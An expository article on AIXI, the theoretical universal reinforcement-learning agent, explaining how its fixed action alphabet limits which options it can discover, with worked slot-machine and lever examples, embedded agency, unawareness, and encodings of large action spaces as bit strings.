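# Fixed action sets in AIXI-style agents and the discovery of new options

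## What is AIXI, and where does its list of actions come from?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. An AIXI agent begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

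AIXI's hypotheses cover anything a computer could simulate, but its actions come from a fixed, finite list that somebody has to write before the first step. Designers may omit things the agent could do. For example, a robot's builders would list its motor commands, but probably not heating its processor or rewriting its own program. Researchers in decision theory and in agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to reason and choose, ask whether an agent like AIXI can ever come to act on such unlisted options.

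No computer can run AIXI, because the weights it needs are uncomputable, but theorists still use it as a limiting case. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence that real systems can only approach. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call it a "foundational theoretical model" and describe their own new agent by comparing it with AIXI.

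### The interaction loop

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent emits an action $a_t$, a symbol from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ called the action alphabet. The environment then returns a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. Each percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and a policy maps each history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

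*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives {left, right, up, down} as a sample action alphabet. It also describes a game in which the player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. The actions are {0, 1, 2}, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, because one head is the most likely result. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and may switch to another guess. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot in the real world, whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations are readings from cameras and other sensors.

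### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's problem was prediction without action. Bits arrive one at a time, and the task is to give a probability for the next one. His solution needs a universal computer $U$, one that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. Suppose that coin flips supply the program, bit by bit. Any particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

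$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program that makes $U$ print a string that starts with $x$, except those that only add bits to a program already in the sum. A string with a short program gets a high probability. For example, a short loop can print a thousand repetitions of "01", while most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

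*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes the same prior as a weighted average of hypotheses, $\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$. $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. The hypotheses $\nu$ are "lower semicomputable semimeasures". A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1, which allows for programs that stop printing. Lower semicomputable means that some program can approximate the semimeasure's values from below.

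Leike bounds the total number of errors in these predictions when a program $p$ prints the sequence. The bound is about 1.4 times the length of $p$ in bits, so a 1,000-bit program allows at most about 1,400 errors, however long the sequence runs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more sceptical about what the theory achieves. A program can only approximate these predictions, and one can't know whether the latest approximation is better than the one before. The prior also depends on the choice of $U$. The priors of two universal computers agree up to a constant factor, but for a given string one can choose the two computers to make that factor as large as one likes.

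### From sequences to environments

What an agent perceives depends on what it does, so Hutter replaced distributions over sequences with environments. An environment $\nu$ takes the actions as input and gives probabilities for the percepts. The expression

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

stands for the probability of the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ when the agent supplies the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. The double bar separates what the environment produces from what it receives. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the arrangement as a Turing machine with two one-way tapes: actions arrive on the input tape, and observations and rewards leave on the output tape. Each percept may depend on everything up to and including the current action, and on no later action.

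The universal mixture $\xi$ is Solomonoff's weighted average carried over to environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The class $\mathcal{M}$ contains all lower semicomputable environments, and therefore every computable one. AIXI is the policy that does best in this mixture. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{e_k\in\mathcal{E}}\;\max_{a_{k+1}\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{e_{k+1}\in\mathcal{E}}\cdots\max_{a_m\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{e_m\in\mathcal{E}}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

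The formula is easiest to read from the right. The bracket adds up the rewards from now through step $m$, the last step whose reward counts. The factor $\xi$ weights that total by how probable the percepts are, given the actions. Each sum over $e$ averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum over $a$ selects the best action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees $e_k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$, so its choice can depend on that percept. The outermost operation is $\arg\max$ because it returns the best action, while $\max$ would return that action's value. Other versions have no final step and discount distant rewards instead, which makes no difference to what follows.

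Learning needs no separate rule. The actions and percepts before step $k$ stand in the formula at their actual values, so a hypothesis that gave the observed percepts a low probability contributes little to the sum. Written out, the weight of an environment after a history is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the percepts, divided by the same quantity for the whole mixture:

$$w(\nu\mid a_{<k}e_{<k})=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})}{\xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})}$$

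This is Bayes' rule.

### A two-step example

Suppose a slot machine has two buttons, so that $\mathcal{A}$ = {left, right}. The agent will press twice and observes only its reward, which is 0, 0.4 or 1. Three environments stand in for the infinite class $\mathcal{M}$, with weights that correspond to descriptions of one, two and two bits.

| Environment | Prior weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
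|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$: right is dead | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $\nu_2$: right always pays | 1/4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| $\nu_3$: right is a coin toss | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

If only one press remained, the agent would choose left, which gives a certain reward of 0.4. Pressing right gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so its expected reward is 0.375.

With two presses the order changes. Suppose the agent starts with right. With probability 3/8 it receives 1, and Bayes' rule moves the weights to 0 for $\nu_1$, 2/3 for $\nu_2$ and 1/3 for $\nu_3$. Pressing right again is now worth 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, well above 0.4. With probability 5/8 it receives 0, and the weights become 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Right is now worth only 0.1, so the agent goes over to left for 0.4. The whole plan is worth

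$$\tfrac{3}{8}\left(1+\tfrac{5}{6}\right)+\tfrac{5}{8}\left(0+0.4\right)=0.9375$$

Pressing left first gives a reward of 0.4 under all three hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing and its weights don't change. The best second press is then left again, for a total of 0.8. Pressing right first has a higher expected total because the agent can use the result to choose its second press. The agent therefore presses right first, without being told to explore.

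### Where the alphabet enters

Suppose that thumping the side of this machine would release a coin every time. The agent's calculation does not include this action, and the definition of AIXI excludes it at three points.

A history is an element of $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*$, a string of alternating actions and percepts, so the agent's record of its own actions contains only symbols from $\mathcal{A}$. Each hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ is a function that takes a history and one more symbol from $\mathcal{A}$, so none has an output for the input "thump". The maximum also runs over $\mathcal{A}$, which here contains only left and right.

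These three have to match. If someone added a third symbol to the maximum alone, the formula would have no value to compare for it, since no environment would define what percepts follow it. Bayes' rule cannot supply that value, because it only moves weight between the functions in $\mathcal{M}$ and does not change their inputs. Random exploration cannot add an action either. AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee propose, predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and with a small probability it ignores its predictions and draws a random action from $\mathcal{A}$.

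The theory does not determine this set. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) lets the user of the model choose any finite action and perception spaces. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". These spaces are among the parameters that remain, along with the universal computer and the horizon or discount. For a board game the choice is obvious because the rules fix the legal moves, but for a robot the engineers have to decide which actions to include.

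The optimality results hold relative to that decision. AIXI achieves the highest possible expected reward averaged over the environments in its class, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, report that AIXI is considered the theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning because that class is arguably the most general. They also warn that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever settling on optimal behaviour. Every agent in the comparison uses the same two alphabets, so the results do not show how AIXI compares with an agent that has a longer list of actions.

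The difficulty comes from the action set being fixed in advance, not from its being finite. Leike assumes finite sets because they help to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In the slot-machine example, a plan consists of a first press and a reply to each of three possible rewards, so there are 2 × 2³ = 16 plans, and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. Finite sets also mean that the agent sends and receives a finite amount of information per step, which is realistic. Leike suggests that compact sets, which can be infinite, might also work. A steering wheel that can turn to any angle would give such a set, but the designer would still have fixed the set in advance by choosing the steering wheel.

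AIXI also assigns no probabilities to its own actions. In the example, the probabilities of the possible rewards sum to 1 given left and to 1 given right. The total over both buttons is 2, so $\xi$ cannot be a probability distribution over whole histories. It gives the probability of each percept if AIXI presses a given button, but not the probability that AIXI presses that button. The maximisation, which is not part of the mixture, determines which button AIXI presses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this maximisation is also a harder computation than any environment in the hypothesis class performs, so AIXI's actions come from a process that its hypotheses do not include. Some variants of AIXI assign probabilities to actions and percepts together.

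### Dualistic and embedded agents

The interaction loop assumes that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Such an agent is called dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. His own brain is not part of the calculation, because it is not in the game. Wyeth and Hutter use the same comparison for AIXI. AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

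Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the world that she is trying to change. What she decides is one more fact about that world, and she has no function from her choices to outcomes that she could examine from outside. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents like her:

- they do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
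- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The features are interrelated. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would make it unclear which events in the world count as the agent's output.

The lack of well-defined channels is the problem that matters most for the action alphabet. A game controller has a definite number of buttons that anyone can list. A computer in a room has a screen and a network port, but it also draws current, warms the air and keeps its program on a writable disk. Whoever lists its actions has to decide which of these effects to count. Leike considers the dualistic picture accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, because the environment contains them and carries out their computations.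 Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI cannot represent that situation even in principle, because it is incomputable and its hypotheses are computable environments, so none of them contains AIXI itself.

### Unawareness and uncertainty

Economists and logicians distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. An agent who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it obtains, whereas an agent who is unaware of the event does not have it in mind at all (Holliday 2024, *A partial-state space model of unawareness*). Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, likewise describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Unawareness also differs from giving an event probability 0. An agent who does that gives the event's negation probability 1 and so has both in mind, and in Holliday's model an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its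 negation.

The slot machine example includes both cases. Once the right-hand button has paid out, the hypothesis that it is dead has weight 0 but keeps its row in the table. Thumping the machine has no weight as an action, not even 0, though the agent might still have hypotheses in which someone else thumps it.

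## What counts as a new option, and which kinds can AIXI's hypotheses describe?

Hutter argues that AIXI would be able to learn any learnable task. This is compatible with AIXI never finding an option its designers left out, because its hypotheses are about percepts, and predicting percepts better does not add a symbol to the set of actions it chooses from.

### The central claim

After a history $h$, AIXI compares its possible actions by a number $Q(h,a)$, the total future reward it expects if it emits $a$ now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The type of this function, meaning the inputs it accepts and the outputs it returns, is

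$$Q:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A}\to\mathbb{R}$$

If an option $b$ is not in $\mathcal{A}$, then $Q(h,b)$ is undefined, which is different from being low or zero. The strongest form of the claim is that for every class of environments over $\mathcal{A}$, every prior on that class and every history, the agent outputs a symbol from $\mathcal{A}$ and has values only for symbols in $\mathcal{A}$.

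The argument does not depend on which environments the class contains. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sometimes uses a class much larger than AIXI's, which includes uncomputable environments, but each of those environments is still a function of actions from $\mathcal{A}$.

Whether an option is new always depends on the list of actions it is compared with, and these lists differ between tasks. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a chess player's actions are the legal moves, a driver's are steering, accelerating and braking, and a programmer's are the programs it could write. An option missing from one of these lists may be on another.

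The claim is also about actions, not their results. Suppose nobody listed "thump the machine" as an action, but pressing left makes a bystander thump it. The coin falls, the agent sees its reward, and it can learn that left is worth pressing. AIXI can therefore benefit from an unlisted option if some sequence of listed actions leads to it.

### Five meanings of "discovering a new option"

People use "new option" for several different events, and the central claim does not rule out all of them. The examples below involve a warehouse robot whose action alphabet consists of motor commands for its wheels and one arm.

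| Kind of discovery | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown effect | A symbol already in $\mathcal{A}$ turns out to do something unexpected | Pushing a certain shelf opens a door |
| New equipment | Something new in the world responds to existing symbols | An engineer installs a lift that starts when the robot drives onto it |
| New symbol | Someone adds a symbol to $\mathcal{A}$ | An engineer fits a second arm and adds commands for it |
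| Side channel | The agent's machinery affects the world without going through its actions | Heat from the processor sets off a thermostat |
| Self-modification | The agent causes a change to the rule that picks its later actions | The robot damages or rewrites the disk that holds its program |

### Unknown effects and new equipment

Both of these are ordinary learning for AIXI. Suppose that pressing left, right, right on the two-button slot machine unlocks a mechanism, after which left pays 1 every time. A short program can compute this behaviour by checking the record of presses for that sequence, so the program is one of AIXI's hypotheses from the start, with a positive weight.

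As in Solomonoff's prediction problem, this weight limits how often the true behaviour can surprise the agent. Let $\nu$ be the true environment, and suppose it involves no chance. The mixture $\xi$ includes $\nu$ with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;2^{-K(\nu)}$$

for the percepts that actually occur. Each time the agent gives the next percept a probability of 1/2 or less, the left-hand side falls by at least half, so this can happen at most $K(\nu)$ times.

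The bound covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that never presses left, right, right gets no evidence about the mechanism. Leike and Hutter state the general result that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not of actions it does not take.

Some effects also come too late for the agent to learn from them. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good. Driving to the charger was always one of its possible actions, but the robot has too little time to learn why it should. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive. In both cases AIXI has a hypothesis that describes the effect but lacks the experience to favour it.

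AIXI's hypotheses can also describe new equipment, even though its effect does not exist when the agent starts. An environment is a function of the whole history, so it can respond to the same symbol differently at different times. For example, a program that simulates a warehouse without a lift until step 1,000 and with one from then on is a single environment in AIXI's class.

Such a program is longer because it has to contain the date of the change. Hutter gives an upper bound of $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant for specifying a number $n$, which for step 1,000 is about 17 bits plus the constant. The program can be shorter if a percept marks the change, such as an image of the engineers at work from the robot's camera, because the program can react to that percept and needs no date.

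Instructions can speed up the learning. Hutter notes that a designer can give AIXI extra knowledge $z$, in any format, as an observation in its first cycles. This lowers the bound on its prediction errors from roughly the complexity of the environment to roughly the complexity of the environment given $z$. Holding a manual for the lift up to the camera should help in a similar way.

### Two listed levers and an unlisted third

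In other cases, the agent's action set has no symbol for the option. Suppose a machine has three levers. The red lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, the blue lever gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and the green lever gives 1 on every pull. The designers connected the agent to only the red and blue levers, so $\mathcal{A}$ = {red, blue} has no symbol for pulling the green one.

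Let $p$ be the probability that the agent pulls red at some step, given everything that has happened so far. Its expected reward at that step is

$$0.4\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5-0.1\,p\;\le\;0.5$$

This holds after every history, so the expected total over 1,000 pulls is at most 500. A player who could reach the green lever would collect 1,000.

The limit of 0.5 does not depend on the agent's beliefs. More data cannot raise it, because even an agent that knew the exact payout of all three levers from the start would have the same limit. The agent's estimate of its future reward may rise above 0.5 for a while, for example after a lucky run on the blue lever. As evidence accumulates, the estimate approaches the true value of the agent's behaviour, which is never more than 0.5.

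Watching someone else does not raise the limit either. Suppose a second player pulls the green lever a hundred times in front of the agent's camera and wins every time. The agent can now predict with near certainty that the player's next pull will win. It represents the green lever as an object, and it may value being near a person who pulls it and shares the winnings. But if neither red nor blue influences that person, this knowledge does not change what the agent can earn.

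AIXI might not even reach 0.5. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that if some sequence of policies approaches the optimal value in every environment of a class, then the agent that maximises over a mixture of that class does so too. Where this theorem applies, the agent approaches the optimal value of 0.5. But no such sequence exists for the class of all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter show that, without further assumptions about the universal computer, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in every problem of choosing between levers with unknown payouts. An unlucky prior could keep it on the red lever at 0.4.

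The choice of rewards matters less than the choice of actions. Catt shows that a Bayesian agent restricted to two possible rewards can learn just as well as one with an arbitrary set of rewards. No similar result can hold for actions, since removing the green lever halves the best achievable reward.

### Adding the green lever

Now suppose an engineer connects the green lever and enlarges the alphabet to $\mathcal{A}'$ = {red, blue, green}. The agent needs a new class $\mathcal{M}'$ of environments that accept all three symbols, and a new universal mixture $\xi'$ over that class. An elementary argument shows how the old and new mixtures are related.

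Every old environment extends to the new alphabet. For example, one can add an instruction to treat green exactly like blue, which makes the program longer by a fixed number of bits. Every new environment also restricts to the old alphabet, because one can run the same program and never give it the symbol "green". For any sequence of actions $a$ that contains only red and blue, it follows that

$$2^{-c}\,\xi(e\,\|\,a)\;\le\;\xi'(e\,\|\,a)\;\le\;2^{c}\,\xi(e\,\|\,a)$$

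for some constant $c$ that does not depend on the length of the history. The left inequality holds because $\xi'$ contains an extension of every environment in $\xi$, at a cost of at most $c$ bits each. The right inequality holds because $\xi'$, when it receives only red and blue, is itself a lower semicomputable environment over $\mathcal{A}$. It is therefore one of the terms in $\xi$ and has a positive weight there.

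Predictions for the old levers therefore stay the same up to a constant factor. If the engineer feeds the agent's old history to the new mixture, most of what the agent learned about red and blue will carry over.

Nothing comparable holds for green, because $\xi$ has no value for a sequence that contains it. Take any environment that fits the old data and extend it in two ways. In $\nu_{\text{good}}$ the green lever always pays, and in $\nu_{\text{bad}}$ it never does. The two give identical probabilities as long as the agent pulls only red and blue, so after any old history $h$ Bayes' rule gives

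$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{good}}\mid h)}{w(\nu_{\text{bad}}\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu_{\text{good}})}{w(\nu_{\text{bad}})}$$

A million pulls of the old levers do not change these odds from the ones the new prior assigned. Old observations can still matter indirectly. If the agent has watched another player win on green, $\xi'$ may give a high weight to the simple hypothesis that the lever works the same way for everyone. But the link between the new symbol and the lever in the camera image comes from $\xi'$ and was not in $\xi$.

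The change from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ is therefore not a Bayesian update, because a different class replaces the old one and someone has to choose its weights. Economists have proposed rules for such cases. One of them, as *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, keeps the ratios of all old probabilities the same. But Halpern and Piermont, in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), consider it far from clear how beliefs should change.

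The choice of weights determines whether the agent ever tries the new lever. Suppose it already knows the payouts of red and blue, has $n$ pulls left, and gives probability $q$ to green always paying and $1-q$ to green never paying. If it tries green once, it can stay there after a win and return to blue after a loss. Its expected total is

$$q\,n+(1-q)\cdot 0.5\,(n-1)$$

compared with $0.5\,n$ for staying on blue. Trying green is better whenever $q>1/(n+1)$. With one pull left, the agent needs to give green a probability above 1/2, but with 99 pulls left anything above 1/100 is enough.

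A different pessimistic hypothesis removes this incentive to explore. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that green always pays and that one pull of green jams the machine, so that no lever pays again. Trying green then has expected value $q\,n$, and the agent tries it only if $q>1/2$, however many pulls remain.

Leike and Hutter turn this idea into a theorem about the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, they construct a universal mixture that puts a large weight on an environment in which every departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this mixture follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold, which they can set as low as they like. If the policy is "always pull blue", the agent may have "green" in its alphabet and never use it. This mixture agrees with all other universal mixtures over the same alphabet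 up to constant factors, so that agreement does not determine how an agent behaves, with new symbols or old ones.

The engineer could have avoided changing the prior by including a third, unused symbol in the alphabet from the start. Connecting that symbol to the green lever later would have added new equipment but no new symbol. AIXI's class would already have contained environments in which the unused symbol does nothing until some step and pulls a lever afterwards. Whether an addition counts as ordinary learning can therefore depend on how many spare symbols the designers included. Hutter suggests making the action space large enough for every need, for instance all strings of length $2^{32}$.

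### Weinbaum and Veitas's objection

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to the agent-environment model itself. They argue that it gives the agent a well-defined boundary, which fixes in advance what kinds of interaction can take place. On their account, the agent can learn about its environment but can affect it only within limits set from the start. They conclude that the model leaves out the process by which something becomes an agent with a boundary, and that this process may itself be a form of intelligence.

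Weinbaum and Veitas base their alternative on a distinction between properties and capacities. An object's properties are more or less fixed, but its capacities depend on what it interacts with, so nobody can list them all. A key has a definite shape, but what it can open depends on which locks exist. Weinbaum and Veitas start from a large population of interacting elements with no agent among them. Some groups of elements affect each other more strongly than they affect the rest, and if interactions within a group make further ones more likely, a boundary forms and becomes sharper. It makes sense to ask which interactions cross the boundary only after this has happened. The boundary can keep shifting as the group gains and loses members.

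The objection is correct about new symbols, where it is equivalent to the type argument. If an agent's boundary shifted to include the green lever, the agent would gain an action that AIXI could not gain by reweighting its hypotheses.

An AIXI agent can change its environment, so the objection is overstated on this point. The agent can break a lever, build a bridge or unlock a mechanism, and later percepts will depend on what it did. The function from histories to percepts stays fixed, but it is like a law of nature, which people cannot change either. The point about capacities is limited in a similar way, because AIXI's existing symbols can keep acquiring new uses indefinitely as the world changes.

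AIXI has hypotheses about computable opponents, since they are computable parts of an environment. Weinbaum and Veitas also say that the model excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents, which is therefore only partly true. It is true of another AIXI, because no environment in the class contains one, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out.

Their proposed remedy is unfinished. They acknowledge that a concept with fewer assumptions is harder to formalize, and they give no rule by which an agent with a shifting boundary would compare a newly acquired option with its old ones. AIXI has a rule for comparing options, but the list of actions must be specified before the rule can be applied.

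### Side channels and self-modification

AIXI might learn to use a side channel even though the channel is not one of its actions. Heat from a processor, for example, is not a symbol in $\mathcal{A}$, so the agent cannot select it the way it selects left or right. But the heat depends on the computation, which depends on the history, and every environment receives the history as input. Some hypothesis might therefore predict when the heat will set off a thermostat, and the agent might learn to use the actions that lead up to it. Whether this works depends on how well a computable environment can model the machinery that runs the agent.

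Self-modification can happen without a new action symbol. If a robot's arm can reach the robot's own disk, the motor commands for changing its program are already in $\mathcal{A}$. The difficulty is that AIXI's formula evaluates every plan by assuming that the same maximisation will choose all later actions. This assumption fails once the arm has changed the program, so the agent may miscalculate the value of the movement that changes it.

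## Can a small fixed alphabet already spell out every action, and will AIXI try them?

AIXI can represent far more actions than its alphabet has symbols, just as a typist can write far more texts than a keyboard has keys. If the agent outputs several symbols in a row, each string can stand for a different action. Two symbols give $2^d$ strings of length $d$, so 20 binary choices can name more than a million actions. Strings of varying length can name infinitely many. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, allow a countably infinite action set and give each action a binary code that is not the beginning of any other code.

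### Encoding actions as strings

Majeed and Hutter (2020) develop this idea in full in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*. They start with an action set $\mathcal{A}$ and a smaller set $\mathcal{B}$ of decision symbols, such as {0, 1}. An encoder $C$ turns each action into a string of $d$ decision symbols, and a decoder $D$ turns each string back into an action. Every string must decode to an action, so the number of actions must equal the number of strings.

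Their example has five actions, $a_1$ to $a_5$. Two bits give only four strings, so they use three bits, which give eight, and assign the three spare strings to copies of $a_5$ that have different labels but the same effect. The choice of code does not affect the results. The table shows one possible code, with invented values for the total future reward after each action.

| Code | Action | Value |
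|---|---|---|
| 000 | $a_1$ | 2 |
| 001 | $a_2$ | 5 |
| 010 | $a_3$ | 3 |
| 011 | $a_4$ | 1 |
| 100, 101, 110, 111 | $a_5$ and its three copies | 4 |

The agent outputs only bits. A buffer between the agent and the environment stores the first bit and returns a dummy percept, which consists of the last real observation and a reward of 0. It does the same after the second bit. After the third it decodes the string, passes the action on to the environment and returns the real percept. If the last observation was $o$ and the agent chooses $a_2$, its history grows by

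$$0\,(o,0)\;\;0\,(o,0)\;\;1\,(o',r')$$

where $o'$ and $r'$ are the environment's actual response.

Since one action now takes three steps, the discount has to change too. If the original agent multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay, the agent that outputs bits needs a factor $\lambda$ with $\lambda^d=\gamma$, so $\lambda=\gamma^{1/d}$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=3$, this is about 0.965.

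Majeed and Hutter prove that the value of a partly finished code is the value of the best action that can still complete it, discounted for the bits that remain. After $i$ bits $x_1\ldots x_i$ this is

$$\gamma^{(d-i)/d}\max_{a\,:\,C(a)\text{ starts with }x_1\ldots x_i}Q^*(h,a)$$

where $Q^*(h,a)$ is the value of action $a$ after the history $h$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the example, a first bit of 0 is worth 0.9^(2/3) × 5 ≈ 4.66, because $a_2$ is still available, and a first bit of 1 is worth 0.9^(2/3) × 4 ≈ 3.73. The agent outputs 0. A second 0 is then worth about 4.83 and a 1 about 2.90, so it outputs 0 again. The last bit decides between $a_1$, worth 2, and $a_2$, worth 5. The agent completes the code 001 and has chosen the best of the five actions without ever comparing more than two things at once.

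The general theorem covers policies that are only nearly optimal. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value never falls short of the best possible value by more than $\varepsilon$. Any policy that is $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$-optimal in the encoded problem is $\varepsilon$-optimal in the original one. With the numbers above, a policy within 0.093 of the optimum in the encoded problem is within 0.1 of the optimum in the original. The proof allows the environment to depend on the whole history, as AIXI's environments do.

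The theorem compares policies for one given environment, but AIXI has to learn which environment it is in. An AIXI agent with the alphabet {0, 1} uses a universal mixture over environments that accept bits. This mixture contains an encoded version of every original environment, and encoding lengthens each environment's program only by the code for the buffer. The argument about the green lever also applies here, so the old and new mixtures agree on encoded histories up to a constant factor. Again, this does not guarantee that the two agents behave alike.

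### Longer plans and fewer states

A small alphabet requires a longer planning horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards more than 44 steps away carry less than 1% of the total weight. Those 44 steps become 132 in the encoded problem. A program that can search only twelve steps ahead can evaluate sequences of twelve actions in the original problem but only four in the encoded one.

Majeed and Hutter accept this cost because binary choices reduce the number of states an agent has to distinguish. Their starting point is a method of Hutter's called extreme state aggregation. It groups together histories after which every action has nearly the same value as before, and treats each group as a single state. An agent can then plan as if the next state depended only on the current state and action, even where this is false, and still get an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the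 number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ has the bound

$$|\mathcal{S}|\le\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The number of actions is in the exponent because two histories belong together only if they agree on every action. With binary choices there are only two values to compare at a time. If each action has a code of $d$ bits, the bound becomes

$$|\mathcal{S}|\le\left(1+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\right)^6\left(\frac{2}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

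For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first formula gives about $3\times10^{21}$ states for the five actions, and the second gives about $4\times10^{11}$ for the eight codes. With 1,024 actions, the first bound has more than 4,400 digits, while the second is about $5\times10^{14}$. Even the smaller bounds are far too large for a practical program, and Majeed and Hutter warn that any reasonable choice of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ makes the bound huge. AIXI gains nothing from the reduction, since it keeps its whole history and has unlimited computation.

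### Short codes for likely actions

Catt generalises the encoding by letting code length depend on how probable the action is. An "action model" $\rho$ assigns a probability to each action in the current situation. An arithmetic decoder, a standard tool from data compression, then converts the agent's bits into actions so that an action with probability $\rho(a)$ takes about $-\log_2\rho(a)$ bits. If all actions are equally probable, all codes have the same length and the method reduces to plain binary encoding.

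In Catt's example, the action model is a language model trained on 9 megabytes of grandmaster chess games. After the first moves of a common opening, the usual reply takes two bits, and an odd knight move to the edge of the board takes fifteen. Catt proves that the value of the bit that completes an action equals the value of that action in the original environment, a counterpart to Majeed and Hutter's result.

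The method also lets an agent switch between tasks with very different actions, such as chess and a text adventure. If a designer averages the action models of $K$ tasks with equal weights, the code for a whole sequence of actions is at most $\log_2 K$ bits longer than under the right model alone, which is three bits for eight tasks.

The action model can come from data, so designers don't have to list the actions by hand. This weakens the objection that they must foresee every action, but does not remove it. In Catt's construction, every action is still a string of limited length over a fixed set of characters, and an action to which the model gives probability 0 has no code.

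### Who builds the decoder?

The agent in Majeed and Hutter's construction does not need to know $\mathcal{A}$, which appears nowhere in its history, but the designer needs to know it to build the buffer. If the designer overlooks a sixth action, all eight codes still decode to the original five, because the encoding only moves the list of actions from the agent to the decoder.

The machine with three levers shows the difference between a string and an action. Its alphabet is {red, blue}, so the agent can output "blue, blue, red". This pulls the blue lever twice and the red lever once, but the green lever does not move, because nothing in the machine decodes the sequence. An engineer could attach a buffer that pulls the green lever whenever this string arrives, which would let the agent pull green without any new symbol. Among the five kinds of new option, the buffer counts as new equipment.

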